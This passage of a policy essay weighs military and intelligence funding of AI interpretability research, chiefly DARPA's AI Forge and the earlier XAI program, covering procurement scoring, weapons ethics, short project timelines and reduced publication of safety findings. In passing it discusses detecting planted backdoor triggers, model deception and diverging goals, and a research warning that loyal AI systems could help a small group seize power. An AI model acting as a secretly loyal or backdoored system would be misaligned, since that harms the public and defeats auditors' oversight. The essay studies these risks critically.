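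Amodei urged companies and academics to do more interpretability research, but he did not ask governments to fund it. He wanted governments to require companies to disclose how they test models before release, including how they use interpretability. He also wanted controls on chip exports to China, so that democracies could use part of a one- or two-year lead to make interpretability more reliable.

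Amodei, Bau and the Federation's fellow all made their cases without discussing the XAI program, although one of its contracts had supported Bau's research. The omission is a significant gap in the Federation's memo in particular, because the fellow expected interpretability to give officials "justified confidence", and the program's user studies had already shown that explanations can increase acceptance without much improving people's predictions.

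The best argument for public money is that agencies can fund work that companies neglect. Joe O'Brien of IAPS welcomed the planned DARPA program and hoped it would also cover other security and reliability research, such as work on interactions between multiple agents, and especially topics that industry neglects. AI Forge's first agenda did include a challenge on groups of agents, some of which an enemy controls, as well as the question of how to stop an agent from carrying secrets between classification levels. Through TrojAI, IARPA already pays researchers to look for planted faults.

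Past evidence suggests that security funding of interpretability helps alignment modestly. The XAI program cost tens of millions of dollars and supported one group whose work became important to alignment interpretability, though DARPA was not trying to fund alignment. AI Forge has at least tried to reach alignment researchers, many of whom read LessWrong, where *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* appeared. But only universities and military academies can lead AI Forge projects, so researchers at companies and nonprofits have to join a project led by one of those institutions.

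### When the funder wants adoption

DARPA says AI Forge tests the hypothesis that research on interpretability, control and robustness can speed up AI adoption by industry and federal agencies. It also tells companies that taking part could improve their credibility in national security. A funder with these goals may be content with research that makes officials trust AI more, whether or not that trust is warranted.

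One reply is that armed forces suffer when they rely on bad systems, so they have more reason to want the truth about a system than the company selling it does. DARPA's demand for verifiable explanations is consistent with this. But the reply is most convincing when mistakes are discovered quickly. A commander will soon notice an agent that orders the wrong parts, but a system built for a major war may not get its first real test for years, and the officials who approved it may have left their posts by then.

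The Federation's proposal to favour interpretable systems would also give bidders a financial reason to raise their interpretability scores. For example, an agency might give each system a score s between 0 and 1, and add an opacity charge of $5 million × (1 − s) to its price before comparing bids.

| Bid | Price | Score | Price with opacity charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 million | 0.9 | $10.5 million |
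| B | $9 million | 0.6 | $11 million |

The agency pays $1 million more for A. The extra money is well spent only if the score reflects real understanding. Heap and colleagues found that a common score for sparse autoencoder features was about as high for random networks as for trained ones. The Federation's fellow concedes that ranking systems by interpretability is currently difficult and suggests that the National Institute of Standards and Technology could develop benchmarks.

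### Obedient systems and bad ends

DARPA wants evidence that a model adheres to "operator intent". Under the usual definition of alignment, a weapon that does what its operator intends is aligned even if the operator intends a massacre. Critics of military AI can therefore accept that security funding serves alignment and still oppose the funding.

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended that states ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people can't adequately predict. Better interpretability could make a weapon more predictable, but it has no bearing on whether a machine should choose people to attack.

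Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker concluded in 2024 that armed forces may need to keep commercial foundation models (large, general-purpose AI models) out of military systems, partly because these models create new ways to attack those systems. DARPA is trying to bring the companies that build such models closer to security agencies.

In 2025, alignment researchers Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warned that a small group could use loyal AI systems to seize power, because the group would need fewer soldiers and officials to cooperate. Good interpretability tools could help auditors discover that someone had secretly trained a model to be loyal to a particular person, but they would be less useful if a government had openly ordered that loyalty.

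Supporters of the funding can reply that armed forces will use AI anyway, and that more predictable weapons should kill fewer people by mistake. This reply is hard to reconcile with the claim that armed forces won't adopt systems they can't predict. If that claim is true, successful research will lead to more AI in weapons. If armed forces would field the weapons anyway, the research can make those weapons safer, but they need it less urgently than supporters suggest. Armed forces probably require better prediction for some uses and not for others, so the same grant could make existing weapons safer and also make new ones acceptable to them.

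### One-year projects

Amodei said in 2025 that he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years. An AI Forge team has 12 months and must prepare a demonstration, so it will sensibly improve a tool that already works rather than start on a basic question that may take much longer.

The XAI program's main contribution to alignment research took years to produce. The same XAI contract supported Network Dissection and, five years later, Meng and colleagues' work on editing facts in language models.

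Short projects suit a field that changes quickly. DARPA updates its agenda every six months, so it can move money away from methods that stop looking useful. It could give a successful team another project. Companies such as Anthropic are also concentrating on quicker results.

But this makes long public projects more valuable. Companies have good reasons to pay for quick work on their own models, and fewer reasons to fund research that may take five years. The White House has also asked for interpretability to be a priority in the next National AI R&D Strategic Plan. Such plans set research goals for the next three to five years, so this one would suit basic science better than AI Forge does.

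### Who can read the results

Researchers outside a program can build only on results they can see. In the 2016 call, DARPA did not expect to restrict the publication of fundamental research, and it strongly encouraged teams to adopt open-source terms. But it could require teams to get permission to publish if the work was likely to reveal how well military systems performed. It also asked for at least the right to use the software for government purposes, which would not have given the public any right to use it.

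EverGlade's *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Initiative*, a summary by a firm that advises applicants, says AI Forge's participants are likewise supposed to share intellectual property with one another, preferably under open-source licences. But they could share it within the forum without publishing it, and an open-source licence for a tool doesn't oblige anyone to report that the tool failed or that it found a hidden fault in a particular model.

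The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, one of AI Forge's government partners, has already become less open. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025. Its duties included unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities and national security risks, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). By November 2026, the centre had changed its name again and stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Congress began asking in August why reports on the safety of AI systems had stopped appearing.

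Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the government could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

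This shows that the public can lose access to safety research even when the work is meant to be unclassified. In August 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the White House was also working with AI companies on secret safety measures. None of this shows that the government will restrict AI Forge's results, since universities will lead the projects and the centre is only a partner.

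Some secrecy is reasonable. Explaining how to detect a planted trigger may help the next attacker hide one, and no army should publish the faults in a weapon it is using. Companies also keep secrets, as Bau and his colleagues complained, so work without government funding isn't necessarily open. But researchers can often publish a method without revealing what they found when they used it on a particular system, and the method is usually more useful to other alignment researchers than the findings.

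### Three approaches compared

AI Forge's assumptions about what could be wrong with a model are closer to those of company research than to those of the XAI program, but it keeps the XAI program's interest in operators. The column on company research mainly describes Anthropic's work.

| | XAI program | AI Forge | Company-led interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended user | Analysts and test operators | Operators, investigators and officials who certify systems | Mainly developers and auditors |
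| What could be wrong with the model | Honest errors, such as false alarms and outdated training | Errors, diverging goals, deception and enemy tampering | Deception, power-seeking, weak safeguards and dangerous knowledge |
| Measure of success | Users' satisfaction, understanding, decisions and appropriate trust | Verifiable explanations and performance on mission-like benchmarks | Reliable detection of most model problems by 2027, in Anthropic's stated goal |
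| Publication | Mostly open, with no restrictions expected on fundamental research | Sharing among participants, preferably under open-source licences | Companies choose what to publish, and often keep model weights closed |
| Time scale | Four years | Up to one year per project, with a new agenda every six months | Five to ten years for reliable diagnosis, in Amodei's 2025 estimate, but much of Anthropic's current work aims to help within 18 months |
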